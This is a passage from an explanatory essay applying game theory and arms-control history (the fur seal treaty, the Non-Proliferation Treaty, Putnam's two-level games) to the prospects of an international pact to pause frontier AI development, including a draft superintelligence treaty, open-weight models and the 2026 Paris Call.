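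Suppose there are ten states, and each state that restrains itself loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that restrains itself alone is 1.5 worse off overall. If two states do so, each is 0.5 worse off, and if three do so, each is 0.5 better off. Three is therefore the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if no other state joins them.

Such a group is also stable. If one of the three states left, the other two would make a loss and stop, so the state that left would lose its 0.5. But no fourth state has reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. The three participants therefore get 0.5 each while the other seven get 3 each, and all ten get less than the 7.5 each would receive if everyone took part.

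Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) examines how a treaty can make joining worthwhile. In this example, membership has to bring a private benefit of more than 1.5. Suppose members share something that outsiders cannot get, and each existing member adds 0.3 to its value for a newcomer. With three members, a newcomer would gain only 0.9, but with six it would gain 1.8, which is enough to bring in the rest. An entry-into-force clause that requires six ratifications can get the group from three members to six.

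One of Barrett's cases is the fur seal treaty of 1911, after which the seal herds recovered. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to stop hunting seals at sea, which had been wiping out the herds. The United States and Russia controlled the main breeding islands, so they gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins taken there. All four also refused to import skins taken at sea, which left a newcomer with few places to sell them.

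In a race, an outsider can overtake the members of an agreement, whereas an outsider that kept hunting seals would have taken some of the benefit without becoming more powerful than the members.

### A third state that keeps going

In the numerical prisoner's dilemma, each leader gets 6 if both show restraint and 3 if both race. Suppose these are yearly payoffs, and the leaders need five years of restraint to make the technology safe, after which they can keep getting 6 a year. A third state, two years behind, has not signed the agreement. If it catches up before the five years are over, the leaders have to join a three-way race in which each of them gets only 1 a year.

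| Third state's speed during the pact | Years until it draws level | Each leader's total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20 |
| 67% | 3 | 25 |
| 50% | 4 | 30 |
| 33% | 6 | 60 |

If the leaders race from the start and stay ahead, each gets 30. A pact that lasts only two years is therefore worse than no pact, even if both leaders keep it. It becomes better than no pact if they can hold the third state below half speed, and it gives its full benefit below 40%. Each leader would give up as much as 30 over the ten years to slow the third state that much.

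Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a pact between the two countries, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. China's participation would make the pause about four times as long, but still far too short for the halt they want, which could last decades. Their estimate may be too pessimistic if the next competitor, like the follower in Gan's main example, slows down as it catches up.

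### Collusion against the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the 1960s, when dozens of states might have built nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Coe and Vaynman, models how they dealt with it through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers had to coerce them. Neither voluntary compliance nor coercion would have worked alone, because coercing every state would have demanded too much of the superpowers, and the willing states needed to know that somebody would stop the others.

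The superpowers also had to work together to stop nuclear weapons spreading to other states. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in the review collection *Article Review Forum 68*, point out that cooperation let them share the burden and protected each from exploitation by the other. If the United States had restrained its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own, the American alliance would have suffered. In August 1977, Soviet officials told the United States that a satellite had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test followed.

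According to the model, the superpowers became willing to collude after seeing how troublesome newly nuclear allies could be. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thinks instead that the decisive change was the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which made both sides want stability. He also thinks Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China. If Nuti is right, two rivals may not police third states together until they feel seriously vulnerable to each other.

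The treaty's effect is hard to measure because the states that joined may have been the ones that did not want the bomb. Coe and Vaynman therefore examined how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. Their findings support their theory, which implies that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had found little effect. Macdonald asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is already eroding the system that superpower cooperation supported.

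### What the outsiders were offered

The arrangement can look like a cartel to a state without nuclear weapons. Verdier (2008) uses that word in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* and works out what such a cartel must give other states.

In Verdier's model, each outsider has a local rival. If only one of them builds the bomb, it gains z at the other's expense and pays a building cost of c. If both build it, each just pays c. The superpowers offer a benefit a for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction d for staying out. A state joins if

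a + d ≥ z − c.

With c at 2, a state whose rivalry is worth 2 joins for nothing. One whose rivalry is worth 5 needs incentives of 3, and one whose rivalry is worth 10 needs 8. A single treaty generous enough for the last state would overpay everyone else, but a separate contract with every state would take endless negotiation. The superpowers do best to combine three methods:

- **The treaty alone** for states that give up little. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had peaceful neighbours and wanted fuel for research reactors. Sweden gave up more. Its prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that it could build a bomb "rather quickly and quite easily", but hoped a great-power agreement would spare it the decision.
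- **Private deals** for states that give up more. When South Korea planned to buy a plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country.
- **Exclusion and sanctions** for states that would cost too much to persuade. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

A superpower's protection was probably worth more to many states than reactor fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that many could do without their own weapons if they were certain that "their" superpower would defend them. Norway ruled out a nuclear programme after joining NATO, while neutral Sweden kept one until 1972.

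The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament. Verdier says that Washington and Moscow never kept this promise, and this became a grievance at every review conference. The Loop's *Nuclear future* objects that states without nuclear weapons have no place in disarmament talks and no right to inspect. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In a 2017 vote, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

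The states without nuclear weapons had one strong source of leverage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for only 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the United States outmanoeuvred most of the world's states in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, which the two superpowers together had failed to do during the Cold War. The nuclear powers then had less reason to keep making concessions, much as a leader has less reason to make them once the laggard can no longer threaten to race.

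### Non-signatories in the draft treaty on AI

The draft treaty on superintelligence relies on similar incentives. States that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stay out could face economic sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, though they assume that both leaders would be very worried about superintelligence. An executive council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be those two countries.

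The proposal is less of a cartel than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because its training ban would also apply to the leaders. But they would keep the strong models they already had, while other states could not train anything as large. A government in Paris or Delhi might conclude that the ban would keep it behind the leaders.

Slowing such a state down would be easier than it was with the bomb, as long as advanced chips come from very few suppliers. But the two leaders do not control all of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The leaders therefore need the Netherlands, an outsider, to cooperate. The draft allows for this by letting the council admit states with specific leverage over AI development.

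Models with downloadable weights are harder to control. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120B. According to Scher and colleagues, training each model took roughly four to five times as much computing as the draft would allow for a new one. A state outside the pact could start from such a model without training it, and no treaty can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

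In the three-player example, suppose the leaders' companies had published a model that put the third state one year behind instead of two. If the third state could then advance at full speed, the pact would last a year and each leader's total would fall to 15. This exaggerates the danger if the third state can run the model but lacks the chips or skills to build a better one. The leaders could forbid further publication, but that would take free access away from the states they wanted to win over.

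### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the longer list. Both lists include nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral AI. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian one.

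*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two leading powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

The declaration is an agreement among companies and states other than the leading powers, and it does not limit the race. Developers commit to building ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments and companies also promise to share information about serious incidents. Developers acknowledge that users may remove safeguards from downloadable models, but also want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the word does not appear in the Canadian text.

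The signatories could still help a later pact between the leaders. Common tests would give inspectors a starting point, and France and Canada are home to Mistral AI and Cohere, two of the companies that might otherwise continue while American and Chinese ones paused. But the signatories have not promised to support such a pact.

### Negotiating at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with foreign governments and with the legislators, parties and interest groups whose approval it needs at home. Putnam calls the deals that would win this domestic approval the government's "win-set". Two states can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

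In the earlier bargaining example, both states preferred a deal to a race as long as the leader got between 4 and 8 of the 10 units. Suppose the leader's legislature would reject anything below 6. The follower must then offer at least 6, so the legislature's resistance helps the leader's negotiator. But if the follower's ruling party also insists on at least 5 for its own side, no deal can pass in both countries, although both would be better off with one. Each government also has a reason to exaggerate the opposition it faces at home, and the other cannot easily check.

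American treaties need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 1999 only 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Putnam calls a failure of this kind involuntary defection, because the government meant to keep its word but could not. It may look much like bad faith to a suspicious rival.

Presidents can win Senate votes for an agreement by making concessions, but those concessions may undo part of it. Before the Senate approved New START in 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. A president who wanted a limit on training runs might have to promise more money for military AI, which would alarm the other side.

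### Promises that outlast a government

Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty. Donald Trump abandoned it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits.

The risk of such a reversal lowers the value of cooperation for both sides. Suppose a new government comes to power in half of all four-yearly elections, and two in five new governments would abandon the pact. The pact then has a 20% chance of ending at each election, or about 5% a year. For a state that already discounts the future by 5% a year, this risk lowers the discount factor from 0.95 to about 0.90. That factor is still high enough to deter a breach that would be discovered within five years, which requires 0.83, but not one that could stay hidden for fifteen, which requires 0.94. Inspections that expose breaches sooner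 can therefore make up for some political instability.

Domestic obstacles can also make a promise more credible. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argues that states keep their international promises more reliably when legislatures regularly take part in making them. In the numerical prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 2 deters a breach. That penalty could then come from a fight in the legislature or a defeat at the next election, even if no foreign power can punish the government.

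American treaties bind later presidents less than the difficulty of ratifying them suggests. A president needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty but in practice has not needed it to leave one. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump took it out of the INF Treaty in 2019. An ordinary law is harder to escape, because Congress has to repeal it. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A pact on AI would be more credible if Congress wrote its limits into law and restricted withdrawal in the same way.

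Such a law could also slow the response to a breakout. If Congress had to vote before American laboratories could resume training, the delay might use up much of the response window. Congress could avoid this by authorising laboratories in advance to resume training if inspectors confirmed a breach.

China's leaders face no independent legislature or contested election, so they may find it easier to carry out an agreement they sign, but little at home would stop them from abandoning it later. Chinese officials would also find it harder to expose a secret breach. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Where such channels work, they make a government's promises easier to believe, because the government is less likely to succeed in hiding a large illegal project.

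### Companies with their own interests

During the Cold War, governments decided how many missiles to buy. In the United States, private companies now own the leading AI models and race against each other as well as against China. A company that secretly broke a pact would keep the profits and bear only a small part of the national loss if the pact collapsed, so it may want to cheat even when its government does not.

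Holding companies to a pact is easier than holding states to one, because a government can inspect laboratories, fine those that break the rules and send their executives to prison. But the government has to be willing to enforce the pact, and a rival may be unable to tell whether it tried. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea with the help of businessmen in several countries, and analysts still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders knew. If a Chinese company broke a pact on AI, Washington would face the same uncertainty about Beijing's role, and it might resume the race even if Beijing had been trying to prevent the breach.

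Companies can also make promises that their governments do not. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting called by King Charles III. Google joined this pledge within weeks of staying out of the Paris Call. Such pledges may improve companies' conduct, but they do not commit Washington to anything and give Beijing little reason to slow down.

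Strict domestic rules can turn companies into supporters of a treaty. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, which made many of the gases that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits. It expected stricter American rules and was developing substitutes, so it had reason to want the same limits on foreign competitors. If American law made an AI company slow down, that company would likewise gain from a pact that slowed its Chinese rivals. Without such a law, the company that expects to win the race has the most to lose from a pact.
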